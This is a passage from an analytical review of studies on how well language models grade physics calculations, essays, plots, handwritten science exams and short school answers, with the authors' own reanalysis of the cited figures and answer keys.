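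The models often did not. The committee's error rose to 0.316, and every model did worse than it had with no solution. They could often judge these answers unaided, so ignorance of the physics cannot explain the change. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the humans had marked fully correct.

False solutions mainly harmed the marking of correct answers. On the 652 of 1,151 questions where human markers had given full marks, the committee's error rose from about 0.08 without a solution to 0.47 with a false one. The overall figures imply that the error on the remaining answers fell from about 0.19 to about 0.11. A wrong answer seldom matches either the true value or the corrupted one, so even a false solution helped the models reject it.

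This also helps to explain why the answers stayed in largely the same order. The committee's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.77, against 0.85 without a solution. Many correct answers lost marks, but enough of them kept some credit to rank above the wrong answers, which stayed near the bottom. A department that looked only at the correlation could easily miss that some students who had answered correctly received zero.

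Some of this deference came from following instructions. The prompt told the models to be strict and to mark by comparison with the supplied solution. It also told them to credit a correct alternative method, but it didn't mention that the solution itself might be wrong, and a model that could return only a whole number had no way to report that it suspected an error. A human assistant with the same instructions might also follow a bad answer key, at least for the first few scripts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, better separates deference that comes from the instructions from deference that doesn't. Its models look for the first false step in a solution, and one version of the prompt presents the reference answer as known to be correct, while another warns that it is unverified and may be wrong.

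More reasoning did not reliably reduce the error caused by a false solution. Step-by-step instructions lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's error with the false solution from 0.369 to 0.253, still more than twice its error when it reasoned without any solution. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a related model that reasons internally before it replies, had a higher error than either, at 0.391. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that its longer reasoning may have gone into elaborating the comparison with the false solution. Anyone who supplies a model solution needs to check it first, since one misprint could lower the marks of every student who got the question right.

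### When all five models disagreed with the humans

Yeadon and colleagues also examined the most extreme disagreements on the school and textbook questions. Without solutions, all five models gave full marks in 13 cases where the human reference was zero (*over-crediting*), and zero in 9 cases where the humans gave full marks (*under-crediting*).

All 13 over-credited answers were to numerical questions worth one mark. According to the researchers, the answers looked right, with sensible units and scientific notation, and the models accepted them without checking the calculation. But two of their published examples depend on what the reader assumes.

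The first asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 28.0 m long, 8.5 m wide and 1.8 m deep. The bottom has an area of 238 m². At that depth, the water exerts a pressure of

1,000 kg/m³ × 9.8 m/s² × 1.8 m = 17,640 Pa,

and so a force of 4,198,320 N. This is exactly the answer that the models accepted and the human marker rejected. The air above the pool adds about 101,300 Pa, which brings the pressure to 118,940 Pa and the force to about 28 million N, the textbook's answer. The original question, as Giancoli Answers, a website of worked solutions, reproduces it, asks for "the total force and the absolute pressure". Absolute pressure includes the air, so the textbook's reading is the better one. The rejected answer is still correct for the force of the water alone.

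In the second example, a man eats food containing 3,000 kcal in a day and loses half of that energy by evaporating water. The student has to find the mass of the water by dividing 1,500 kcal by the latent heat, the energy needed to evaporate each kilogram. College Physics Answers, a similar website, uses 580 kcal/kg, the value at body temperature, and gets the textbook's 2.59 kg. Nave's *Phase changes* also gives the value at boiling point, 539 kcal/kg, which leads to 2.78 kg. The models accepted an answer of 2.76 kg, which almost certainly came from a latent heat near the boiling-point value. Sweat evaporates well below 100 °C, so a strict marker could fairly reject that answer. But the error is in the choice of constant, and it changes the result by less than 7%.

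When the models had the correct solutions, the 13 cases of over-crediting fell to 2. In one, a question about a fair comparison between a hot-water bottle and a heated seed pack, the models accepted an answer that the human marker found too vague. The other may not be a model error. Yeadon and colleagues paraphrase the question as asking for the force on a cork pushed into a jug of wine, and they fault the accepted answer, about 5,882 N, for giving the force on the base of the jug. But the original question in OpenStax's *Problems & Exercises* asks for the extra force on the base, which is 14.0 cm wide, when a host pounds in a cork 2.00 cm wide with a force of 120 N.

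The liquid transmits the added pressure equally throughout, so the force grows in proportion to the area:

120 N × (14.0 / 2.00)² = 5,880 N.

College Physics Answers gets the official answer of 5,760 N by subtracting the 120 N applied to the cork, taking "extra" to mean the force beyond what the host applied. "Extra" more naturally means the force that the blow added to the bottom, and on that reading the models accepted a correct answer. Only two cases are left, so one doubtful answer key affects the result considerably.

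The models under-credited answers for different reasons. Some questions asked for rough estimates, such as how many books would fit in a library with 3,500 m² of floor, shelves eight high and corridors 1.5 m wide. The textbook's answer is 600,000. If each book takes up 4 cm of shelf and the shelves are 25 cm deep, the library holds about 700,000 books with shelving on both sides of each unit and 400,000 with shelving on one side, so a marker has to accept a range of answers. Other questions asked for explanations, and the models gave no marks for sound physics expressed in unfamiliar words.

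Differences in rounding also led to marking errors. One question asks how much longer, in yards, a 100.0-metre football pitch is than a 100.0-yard American football field. The textbook's answer is 9.4, and all five models gave zero to 9.361, which is the same number before rounding. Yeadon and colleagues attribute this to the models requiring an exact match. That is a natural explanation when a model has the textbook's answer, but a model without it has no obvious answer to match. The models gave no reasons for their marks, so the cause remains a guess.

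Supplying the solutions raised the number of under-credited answers from 9 to 12. A solution helps a marker spot a wrong number, but it helps much less with a correct answer that is rounded or worded differently, because the marker still has to recognise that the two are equivalent. It can also make the marker more rigid by suggesting that only one form is acceptable. The prompt may have contributed too, since only the version with solutions included the instruction to "be strict about what earns credit".

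Nine and twelve are small numbers, and the difference could be chance. The 652 fully correct answers are better evidence. The committee's error on them was 0.079 without a model solution and 0.084 with one, so the solution did not help. All the improvement came from the other answers, where the error fell from about 0.19 to about 0.08. In a class where most students answer correctly, a model solution would therefore improve accuracy only a little, and the errors to look for would be correct answers marked down.

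### Essays that humans could not rank either

For the essays, Yeadon and colleagues used scripts that each contained five pieces of about 300 words, some by students and some by AI systems. Five experienced markers graded every script out of 100 without knowing who had written it. The average of their five marks was the reference.

Without guidance, the models marked much more harshly than the humans, with an average of 52.4 against 66.3, a difference of more than one class in the British degree system. The committee's mean absolute error was 13.4 marks. Errors for single models ranged from 9.6 for Grok 4.1 to 25.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a student's result could depend heavily on which model graded the essay. Guidance on what the course had covered made some models more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's error fell from 11.0 to 8.7 marks, but Grok 4.1's rose from 9.6 to 14.5.

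Next, the researchers added five marked examples for each essay question. The committee's error dropped to 3.2 marks, less than half the average gap of 6.8 between two human markers, but its rank-order agreement with the human average was only 0.03. The examples had not taught the models which essays deserved higher marks. The marks on the examples were so close together that a model could learn from them alone to give nearly every essay about 13 out of 20.

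A rough calculation shows how little an error of 3.2 marks proves here. Single human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1 and, by the intraclass correlation, a reliability of only 0.035. The average of five such marks should therefore have a standard deviation of about

6.1 × √(0.035 + 0.965/5) ≈ 2.9.

If the averages follow a normal distribution, giving every script 66 without reading it would produce an average error of about 2.3 marks. The committee with examples had a larger average error. The human markers' gap of 6.8 looks large by comparison because it is the difference between two individual marks, rather than between one mark and an average of five.

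It would be easy to conclude from the correlations that the models cannot mark essays, but the human marks were too noisy to support this. Two human markers agreed with each other on the order at an average of only 0.05. With a reliability of 0.035 and five markers, the ceiling formula gives

√[(5 × 0.035) / (1 + 4 × 0.035)] ≈ 0.39

as the highest correlation that a perfect marker could expect. The reliability is itself uncertain. At the top of its 95% interval, 0.11, the ceiling would be 0.62, and the bottom of the interval is below zero, which would leave no shared order for any grader to find. Claude Opus 4.5's correlation without guidance was 0.15, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.39. On 55 scripts, the data cannot distinguish a Claude that ranked the essays about as well as anyone could from a Claude that ranked them at random.

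The result therefore reflects the essay task at least as much as the models. Yeadon and colleagues conclude something similar and advise departments to check whether their human markers agree with each other before asking whether a model can replace one. The finding that the models mark harshly is more reliable because it depends only on averages.

The result also does not extend to all essays. GPT-5.4's ranking of the longer psychology assignments from Cambridge was much closer to the human ranking, although the University of Cambridge reports that the models gave all the assignments middling marks.

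### Plots

The plots came from a Durham laboratory course in which students write programs to explore topics such as numerical integration. Students and AI systems produced 100 submissions of 14 plots each, and three people marked every plot from 0 to 5. Only GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro graded the plots, because the other two models did not accept images. Each model was given the task, the notebook of code and text leading up to the plot, and the plot. For marking guidance, it had only the description of the scale that the human markers had used, with no reference solution.

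The models agreed closely with the human markers. Claude's ranking of the submissions was closest to the humans', with a Spearman correlation of 0.91, followed by Gemini at 0.88 and GPT-5.2 at 0.84. Gemini's marks were closest to the humans', with an average error of 4.2 out of 70 for a whole submission, compared with 6.6 for Claude and 7.1 for GPT-5.2. Pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks on average, so Gemini was about as close to the human marks as some of the humans were to one another. Claude's QWK was also lower than Gemini's, at 0.80 compared with 0.93, because its marks were further from the humans'.

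The models' marks also varied less than the human marks, with a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points against 21.8, and the models were too generous to the weakest plots. Adding up 14 marks hides some of the error on each one. The committee's fractional error on a single plot was 0.16, so a teacher who wanted to tell a student which plots were poor would get less reliable help than the totals suggest.

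Including both student and AI-generated plots made the ranking easier. The human markers gave the students' submissions an average of 64.3 out of 70 and the AI-generated ones 40.7. Together with the overall average and spread, those figures imply that the gap between the two groups accounts for more than half of the variation in the human marks. A grader could reach a high correlation largely by recognising that the AI-generated plots were worse. A grader should detect that real difference in quality, but ranking the students among themselves is harder. The correlation for the students' plots alone would better indicate how the models would perform in a class.

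### Other differences between the tasks

Yeadon and colleagues attribute the contrast to how clearly each task ties marks to features a marker can see. A marker can check whether a plot's axes are labelled, and a calculation usually has a right answer. An essay mark depends on a broader judgement of accuracy, relevance and argument, which two markers may reach in different ways. The explanation is plausible and fits the good results on plots, which have no single correct answer but do have visible faults.

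The study cannot isolate that cause, though, and the researchers do not claim that it can. The human markers judged the essays to be all of similar quality, while the plots ranged from very poor to excellent, and a wider range by itself raises correlations. A fairer comparison would need essays that varied in quality as much as the plots did, including some that the markers agreed were bad.

Another limitation is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than students, wrote the answers to the structured questions. That work began with *The Impact of AI in Physics Education* (Yeadon and Hardy, 2023), which tested a language model on 1,337 physics questions. The older models were useful here because they made mistakes to mark. Models from 2026 would have answered nearly everything correctly.

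Yeadon and colleagues treat their figures for these questions as an upper limit on performance with real students, since a model might find another model's answers familiar and so easier to mark. Their essay results showed no sign that models favour AI-written work, although the same may not hold for calculations. Humans gave almost the same average mark to essays by people (66.2) and by AI systems (66.4), but the models gave lower marks to the AI-written ones. Students' answers could be easier to mark in one respect, because GPT-3.5 tends to present a wrong number as neatly as a right one, and the researchers attribute the over-crediting to that kind of polish.

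The models received the calculations and essays as typed text and the plots as clean, computer-generated images, whereas most physics exam scripts are handwritten.

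## Partial credit and handwritten working in science exams

An exam script can contain several mistakes, crossed-out attempts and a calculation that continues two pages later. To mark it, a model has to read the handwriting, find the first mistake and decide how much credit to give the later steps.

### Errors that carry through

A three-mark question might ask how long a 2,000 W heater takes to warm 0.50 kg of water from 20 °C to 80 °C, given that each kilogram needs 4,200 J per degree. If a student subtracts wrongly and gets a temperature rise of 50 °C, but does everything else correctly, the mark depends on whether the mark scheme gives credit for later steps that use the wrong value.

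| Step | Correct value | Student's value | Final-answer rule | Fixed-value rule | Follow-through rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature rise | 60 °C | 50 °C | – | 0 | 0 |
| Energy (mass × 4,200 × rise) | 126,000 J | 105,000 J | – | 0 | 1 |
| Time (energy ÷ power) | 63 s | 52.5 s | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Under the final-answer rule, the marker looks only at the last line. Under the fixed-value rule, the marker compares the number at every step with the one in the model solution, so a student who makes a single slip in subtraction still loses all three marks. Under the follow-through rule, the marker checks whether each step follows from the student's own earlier value.

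Follow-through is the hardest rule to apply. The marker has to work out 0.50 × 4,200 × 50, which is not in the model solution, and notice if the student then makes another mistake. A slip that makes the rest of the problem trivial also deserves less generous marking, because it leaves the student with little to demonstrate.

At least some of the time, recent models can deduct points for an error and still give credit for later work affected by it. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) includes a made-up student answer to an eight-point trigonometry question that leaves out a negative square root. Gemini 3.8 Flash withheld the two points for that step but still gave the half point for writing out the final solution set, even though it was incomplete.

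### Reading a thermodynamics exam

In January 2024, engineering students at ETH Zurich took a thermodynamics exam with four problems in 18 parts. The 252 students who agreed to take part in a study had filled 3,041 pages. Two teaching assistants marked each problem, and *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024) compared their marks with those of GPT-4-32k. Because that model accepted only text, a program called Mathpix first turned the handwriting into typed equations, and GPT-4V, which accepts images, described the diagrams in words.

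Many errors arose before marking began, when the handwritten work was converted to text. Mathpix treated crossed-out work as a picture, and GPT-4V sometimes transcribed it as if the student had wanted it marked. Boxes around answers caused similar problems. When GPT-4V read whole pages by itself, it transcribed a final temperature of 293.12 K as 33.72 K. One problem asked for a graph of temperature against entropy, which engineers write as *s*. GPT-4V described the "S" on the horizontal axis of one student's graph as possibly standing for distance.

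For the whole exam, the correlation between the model's totals and the human totals was about 0.68 (Pearson's r; R² = 0.46). Of the students the model passed, 95% had also passed with the human markers, but the model failed about half of those the humans had passed.

Misread handwriting probably explains much of the drop on real scripts. An earlier study reached an R² of 0.84 on invented, typed solutions. But those solutions were also longer and more explicit than those of students in an exam, who leave out steps a marker would like to see, so either difference could have caused the drop.

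### Whether finer rubrics lower accuracy

Kortemeyer and colleagues had the model mark the first problem, worth 15 points, by 22 rubric items, by the problem's five parts, and as a whole. R² was 0.58 with items, 0.56 with parts and 0.43 with a single total, so the finest rubric did not lower accuracy. The comparison is slightly confounded because the model received the detailed rubric when it marked by item but a worked solution in the other two cases.

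The main problem with the fine rubric was that GPT-4-32k often skipped items or gave more points than an item was worth. The researchers had to repeat the request until they got a complete set of marks, so they marked the rest of the exam by parts. The model also made an arithmetic error when grading with a single total. In one run, it gave the five parts 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points but reported a sum of 11.5 instead of 11.

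Finer rubrics might still be expected to do worse, because each extra decision is another chance to be wrong. This holds when the model has to match a human on every decision. If it agrees with the human on 92% of yes-or-no items and its errors are independent, it will agree on all of three items 78% of the time (0.92³), but on all of 22 items only 16% of the time.

The total behaves differently, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the 15 points are divided equally among n items, and the error on each item has a standard deviation of 40% of that item's value. The standard deviation of the error in the total is then

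0.4 × 15 / √n,

which is 6 points for one item but only 1.3 points for 22. This advantage disappears if the errors are linked. When an error on one item comes with errors in the same direction on the others, they add up instead of cancelling.

The researchers published all ten runs of the model on one student's script, which allows a rough test of whether its marks for different items vary together. Given the variation in each item, the standard deviation of the total would have been 1.06 points if the items had varied independently and 4.69 if they had been perfectly correlated. It was 2.75, with totals from 5.5 to 14.5, so the items were clearly linked. When the model marked the same script by parts, the standard deviation of the total was only 1.18. These figures come from one script and measure how much the model varied between runs, not how far its marks were from the human mark.

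The same script shows that a total can be accurate even when the marks for individual items are not. The model's average over the ten runs was 11.54 points, and the teaching assistants gave 11.5. But the model gave about 2.7 points across five items for which the humans gave nothing, and gave almost exactly that much less than they did on other items. Across all 252 scripts, the model's marks for different items were also more strongly correlated with each other than the humans' marks were. Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest that the model judged each solution as a whole and had little ability to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. They let the model give fractions of an item, so their data do not test strict yes-or-no decisions.

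The wording of a rubric can link items as well. In *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024) marked the same exam with GPT-4-Turbo, one part at a time. Many of their criteria required a particular number, as in the fixed-value rule above. In the criterion for a temperature in the aircraft engine, they added that the value was "most likely also incorrect" if the student had not earned credit for the equation. This is usually true, but it may lead the model to withhold the mark for the value without checking whether the student used the faulty equation correctly.

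Long rubrics also leave more room for mistakes by their writers. One criterion concerned the internal energy of a mixture of 99.5% liquid and 0.5% vapour. With the values in the rubric, this is

0.995 × 418.94 + 0.005 × 2,506.5 = 429.4 kJ/kg,

but the rubric gave 418.94, the figure for the liquid alone, as the correct value for the mixture. A model that trusted the rubric could reject a correct number, as the Durham models did with false solutions. Rewriting other criteria after studying the model's marks did not help overall, and R² for the whole exam fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.43.

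### Judging typed explanations

When answers are typed, a model doesn't have to read handwriting, so its marking errors are more likely to be errors of judgement. Chen and Wan (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, asked students at the University of Central Florida to explain in words how they had solved three mechanics problems in exams. Two humans and GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, marked each explanation on three yes-or-no items about the physics, such as whether the student had used conservation of energy. They did not mark the arithmetic. GPT-4o received no marked examples or model solution.

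| Problem | Answers | Humans agree on all three items | GPT-4o agrees with each human | GPT-4o differs from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on two water slides | 96 | 74% | 78% and 72% | 14% |
| Ball launched by a spring | 83 | 72% | 82% and 77% | 8% |
| Colliding boulders | 77 | 70% | 66% and 77% | 17% |

These are GPT-4o's results with the best rubric, taking its most common answer from five runs. By this measure, it agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other. On the water slides, it matched one of the humans on 92% of the items and on all three items in 78% of the answers, which is the rate the multiplication above gives for independent errors.

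Chen and Wan compared several prompts. Asking the model to compare the student's explanation with each rubric item before deciding worked well on the first two problems. A stricter template, which made the model quote the rubric and the student in fixed sentences, did worse on the water slides problem.

The wording of the rubric mattered more. On the spring problem, GPT-4o gave no credit to students who left out the spring's final energy, even though it was zero. It also looked for one expression for the height and failed to recognize the same quantity described in words. After Chen and Wan explained both cases in the rubric, the share of answers on which GPT-4o differed from both humans fell from 22% to 10%. On the boulders, by contrast, explanations an instructor had written in advance reduced agreement, apparently because the model accepted only the listed expressions. Replacing them with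 notes on errors the model had made restored the agreement.

These improvements may be smaller on new answers, since Chen and Wan tested the revised rubrics on the same answers that had revealed the errors. They also left out ten students who had correctly solved the boulder problem using the law of cosines, a method the rubric had no items for. A marker in a real exam would have to grade those students' answers.

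### A chemistry exam, marked from the page

By 2025, models could mark directly from images of handwritten work. Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini on an ETH Zurich exam with 46 parts. Of the 459 students, 296 took part in the study, giving 13,616 answers to mark. The model received an image of one page of student work and an image of the matching rubric page.

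R² was 0.91 for the total score but ranged from 0.61 to 0.85 for the six individual problems. Cvengros and Kortemeyer attribute the difference to errors that cancelled out in the total. Agreement on individual answers depended on the type of question.

| Question type | Parts | Exact agreement | Normed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Short answer | 6 | 74% | 0.55 |
| Reaction equation | 3 | 66% | 0.50 |
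| Multiple choice | 9 | 69% | 0.37 |
| Numerical | 18 | 65% | 0.34 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 65% | 0.31 |
| Combination | 4 | 36% | 0.13 |
| Drawing | 1 | 56% | 0.13 |
| Graphing | 1 | 33% | −0.10 |

The last column is based on F1, which is high for a particular mark only if the model gives that mark to most of the answers that deserve it and to few others. The researchers averaged F1 over all possible marks, so that a rare mark counts as much as a common one, and rescaled the average so that 1 is perfect and 0 is equivalent to guessing.

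They conclude that the model marked text and reaction equations most reliably, and numerical and graphical work less so. The result for graphs is clear on either measure, but it rests on one question. The result for calculations depends on the measure, because exact agreement was almost the same for reaction equations (66%) and numerical answers (65%). On the graphing question, the model matched the human mark 33% of the time, while random guessing among the five possible marks would match it about 20% of the time, so the negative score doesn't mean that the model did worse than chance. The rescaling assumes that every mark is equally common.

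Some of the errors clearly came from misreading the student's work. In a sketch of electron energy levels, o4-mini counted the arrow of the energy axis as an extra electron and gave no credit for a correct answer. It also read a cross in a true-or-false table as being in the wrong column, and matched the right acidity values to the wrong hydrogen atoms because it misread the student's labels.

Some of the model's errors are harder to classify as misreading or misjudgment. It gave full marks to an equation that started from 2Na⁺ and H₂⁻ instead of 2Na and H₂, so that the electric charges did not balance. It may have missed the small charge signs, or it may have read them but not recognized that they mattered. Human graders misread things too. A teaching assistant gave the mark to a student who wrote Ti (titanium) instead of Tl (thallium). Cvengros and Kortemeyer present all these cases as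 anecdotes and give no counts, so their paper doesn't show how many of the model's errors came from reading and how many from judging.

The teaching assistants and the model also treated carried-through errors differently. If a student took a wrong value from one part into the next and then used the right method, the teaching assistants usually recalculated with the student's value and gave full credit. The model was given one page at a time, so it could not check a value from an earlier page. This may be one reason it marked more harshly. It gave too few points on 24% of answers and too many on 14%. On average, its marks were 0.08 points too low per part, or nearly 4 points over the 60-point exam.

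### Whether reading has improved more than judging

The clearest evidence of progress comes from the thermodynamics exam. In *What a difference two years make*, Kortemeyer (2026) had GPT-6 Astra mark the same 252 scripts in November 2026. The model received a scan of each student's entire exam, along with the questions, worked solutions and rubric. It made 95 all-or-nothing decisions per exam, and a separate program added up the points. The model was told to accept equivalent methods and work that followed consistently from an earlier mistake. The table gives R² between its marks and the teaching assistants' marks.

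| Work | GPT-4-32k, from a transcript | GPT-4-Turbo, from a transcript | GPT-6 Astra, from the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation of a mean temperature | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Diagram of an engine process | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Calculation of a gas's pressure and mass | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Whole exam | 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.94 |

A model that makes 95 small decisions can therefore produce accurate totals. GPT-6 Astra marked slightly high, by about 1.8 points out of 69.5 for students at every level, which could matter to a student just below the original pass mark of 26. On the gas calculation it was more lenient with weak answers, and the fitted line gives a machine mark of about 1.1 out of 5.5 where the teaching assistants gave zero. Kortemeyer reports agreement for parts, problems and the whole exam but not for single criteria, so some wrong decisions may cancel out in the combined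 marks.

Grading improved most on the diagram, which the older systems had also read least accurately. This suggests that better reading mattered, but it does not show how much, because Kortemeyer also changed the model, the rubric, the follow-through rule and the amount of context when removing the transcript. The exam and its solutions had also been public, so GPT-6 Astra may have been trained on them, although they would not reveal what each student had written. Researchers could isolate the effect of reading by having the same model grade both the scans and accurate typed copies of the same scripts, then comparing the marks.

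*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* offers more direct evidence that the remaining difficulty is judgement. The models made almost no errors on perfect scripts, so the paper concludes that reading handwriting no longer limits them. This inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a model can guess an unclear symbol in a perfect solution from what the correct working requires. In a flawed solution, the same kind of guess could replace the student's mistake with the correct symbol.

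Schaus and Ronval found similar results. They studied mathematics, not science, but had two models mark the same images with the same rubrics. The scripts came from a Belgian entrance exam for engineers held in June 2026, too late for either model to have seen the questions in training. On 1,752 scripts in four subjects, Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.92 to 0.97. GLM 5.3 Flash, a smaller model that anyone can download, nearly matched it on geometry, with a correlation of 0.93 and almost no bias, but gave 4.9 points too many out of 50 on calculus.

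GLM's written justifications showed that it accepted steps in long derivations because the formulas looked right, without checking that each line followed from the one before. Reading handwriting was probably not its main problem, since it did not struggle with geometry. Human markers also made mistakes. Among the largest disagreements with Gemini, Schaus and Ronval found several cases where a human marker had clicked the wrong box, including full marks for a blank answer.

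A worked solution can still make this kind of judgement easier. In *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Perš, Muhovič and colleagues had models mark engineering quizzes at the University of Ljubljana using a text summary of the lecturer's handwritten solution. Without the summary, the models gave marks that were systematically too high. This fits the Durham results, where a correct solution mainly helped models reject wrong answers.

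There is good evidence that models read handwriting and diagrams much better than they did in 2024, but no study shows that their reading has improved more than their judging. The choice of model still affects students' results. On the Belgian calculus exam, Gemini's pass/fail decisions matched the human markers' on 89% of scripts, and GLM's matched on 77%.

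## Wording and meaning in school science answers

On the Belgian calculus exam, GLM 5.3 Flash accepted steps because the formulas looked right. Written explanations can mislead a grader in a similar way. Suppose students have to explain what happens to the particles in a cup of water as the sun warms it. One writes, "the partikels get more enrgy so they moov faster". Another writes, "As the water gains thermal energy, its temperature increases, which decreases the kinetic energy of its particles." The misspelled answer is correct, while the fluent one is wrong despite using all the right terms, because kinetic energy is the energy of motion and particles in warmer water move faster.

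A marker who goes by meaning would credit a correct answer with misspellings and reject a fluent but wrong one, while a marker who goes by wording might do the opposite. On most real answers the two would give similar marks, because students who understand the science usually know its vocabulary. A model's high agreement with human markers across a class therefore doesn't show whether it grades by meaning or by wording.

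### Ten questions and 890 results

Much of the research on short school answers uses ASAP-SAS, a public dataset from a 2012 competition. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (Shermis, 2024) describes the dataset's 25,683 answers, which American students in grades 8 and 10 (aged about 13 to 16) wrote in state tests. Five of the ten questions are on science and five on English. Pairs of human markers averaged about 0.9 on QWK, the chance-corrected measure of agreement. The competitors' programs, which predate modern language models, averaged 0.72.

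In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 QWK values from eight studies that tested language models on these questions. Hardy then used a regression to estimate how QWK varied with the question and the model, allowing for differences between studies and training methods.

Agreement was lower on reading questions than on science questions, by about 0.10 for a model that would otherwise reach a QWK of 0.78. It was also lower for decoders than for encoders. An encoder, such as BERT, learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. A decoder, such as GPT or Llama, learns by predicting each word from the words before it, which also allows it to write text. A tenfold increase in model size added about 0.02 to a QWK of 0.78.

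Hardy also looked at each model's vocabulary, the set of word fragments it uses to split up text. Agreement seemed best with a vocabulary of moderate size. Hardy suggests that a small vocabulary breaks a child's misspelling into too many pieces, while a large one includes fragments that rarely appeared in training. But each family of models tends to have its own vocabulary, so another difference between families could explain the pattern.

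How closely human markers agreed on a question did not predict how well the models would grade it. The clearest example is a reading question that asked students to name one trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Human markers agreed almost perfectly, at 0.97, but GPT-4 reached only 0.50. Models often accepted "frustrated" or "helping", which describe how Rose felt or acted in one scene rather than her character. Supplying the whole story and more detailed instructions made little difference in Hardy's informal trials. On another reading question, the human markers reached only 0.75, and a Llama model in *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) reached 0.77.

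Ten questions are too few to rule out a link, however. Hardy's estimate is zero, but its 95% interval is wide. From the question with the least human agreement to the one with the most, a model's QWK could plausibly fall from 0.78 to about 0.63 or rise to about 0.88. A question that teachers find easy to mark may still be hard for a model, so a department should check agreement on each question separately.

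### How large the decoder gap is

Hardy's abstract puts the gap between decoders and encoders at 0.37, which overstates it. The regression did not use QWK directly but a transformed version, Fisher's z:

z = ½ ln[(1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK)]

On the z scale, decoders scored 0.39 lower. The equivalent drop in QWK depends on the baseline. Hardy's baseline is a QWK of 0.78, or 1.05 on the z scale. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.66, which corresponds to a QWK of 0.58, a drop of about 0.20. From a baseline QWK of 0.90, the drop would be only 0.11. Converting −0.39 directly to QWK gives −0.37, which is the size of the drop only for a grader that starts from a QWK of zero.

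Hardy advises readers to rely only on the direction of the estimates, not their magnitude. For decoders, even the direction is uncertain. Only three of the seven versions of the main analysis gave a 95% interval that excluded zero. Hardy then removed two studies with suspect results, leaving 490 values, and only one of nine further versions detected the gap. The benefit of size also disappeared. Lower agreement on reading questions held up in every version.

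### Next-word training or lack of practice

Hardy attributes the decoders' results to their training in predicting the next word. This training rewards fluent text and familiar patterns, whereas grading requires judging what the whole answer shows about the student's understanding. A grader with this weakness might well accept the fluent wrong answer about the water.

But the encoders also had the advantage of *fine-tuning*, which is further training, here on marked answers to the same questions. All 320 results from BERT and similar models came after fine-tuning, while 490 of the 570 results from generative models came from models that researchers had prompted without it. One study supplied 360 of those 490, with a median QWK of only 0.45. The regression includes a term for the training method, but it cannot cleanly separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of how the models first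 learned language, because the two differences nearly always occur together.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* fine-tuned both kinds of model on the ten questions and also prompted GPT-4.1 with a rubric and ten marked answers for each possible score. In *ALICE*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders and four Llama models to match answers to the levels of a rubric.

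| Study | Grader | Fine-tuned on marked answers | Average QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability from the Ground Up* | Human markers | – | 0.88 |
| | GPT-4.1 (decoder) | No | 0.63 |
| | BERT and DeBERTa (encoders) | Yes | 0.75 and 0.76 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B (decoder) | Yes | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Sun and colleagues | Four encoders | Yes | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| | Four Llama 3.2 models (decoders) | Yes | 0.77 to 0.79 |

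With fine-tuning, the decoders did at least as well as the encoders, so next-word training doesn't prevent a model from reaching the encoders' level. A lack of fine-tuning on the questions is a more likely reason for most of the gap. The table doesn't show that decoders are inherently better at marking, because the Llama models are also several times larger than the encoders.

Hardy's explanation also implies that decoders should lose more than encoders on reading questions, where meaning matters most. The further analyses did not find this. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, BERT's QWK fell from 0.79 on science to 0.69 on literature, and one of the Llama models fell by the same amount. Interpreting a story seems harder for both kinds of model.

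The models in the meta-analysis are also old. The generative ones include GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and none is later than the GPT-4.1 family. Sun and colleagues tested a somewhat newer model, GPT-5-mini, on 3,096 German school answers to 22 science and mathematics questions. For the science answers, experts had also judged how well each student used particular concepts, such as thermal energy. One level, "use without content", was for students who mentioned a concept without saying anything about it, which comes close to a direct test of the difference between wording and meaning.

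On questions that were new to all the models, GPT-5-mini judged the use of concepts with a QWK of 0.70, while the best fine-tuned model reached 0.65. On scientific skills, such as giving evidence or reasoning from it, GPT-5-mini reached only 0.33, while the best fine-tuned model reached 0.56. Human agreement was 0.72 to 0.86 for concepts and 0.65 to 0.78 for skills, depending on the subject. The figures for concepts and skills are not strictly comparable, because most skills had only two levels, present or absent. But the fine-tuned models did better on the same skill labels, which suggests that GPT-5-mini was worse at recognising a student's reasoning than a student's concepts.

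### Keywords as a shortcut

A grader that relies on wording might look for keywords. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) at the University of Georgia investigated this using Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that many others now outperform. They used 12 middle-school science questions, mostly on physics, with 100 student answers to each. In one, students had to explain what happens to particles of water and red dye when someone drops a coated sweet into cold, room-temperature and hot water. The human rubric for each question listed separate rules, such as stating that the particles move faster in hotter water.

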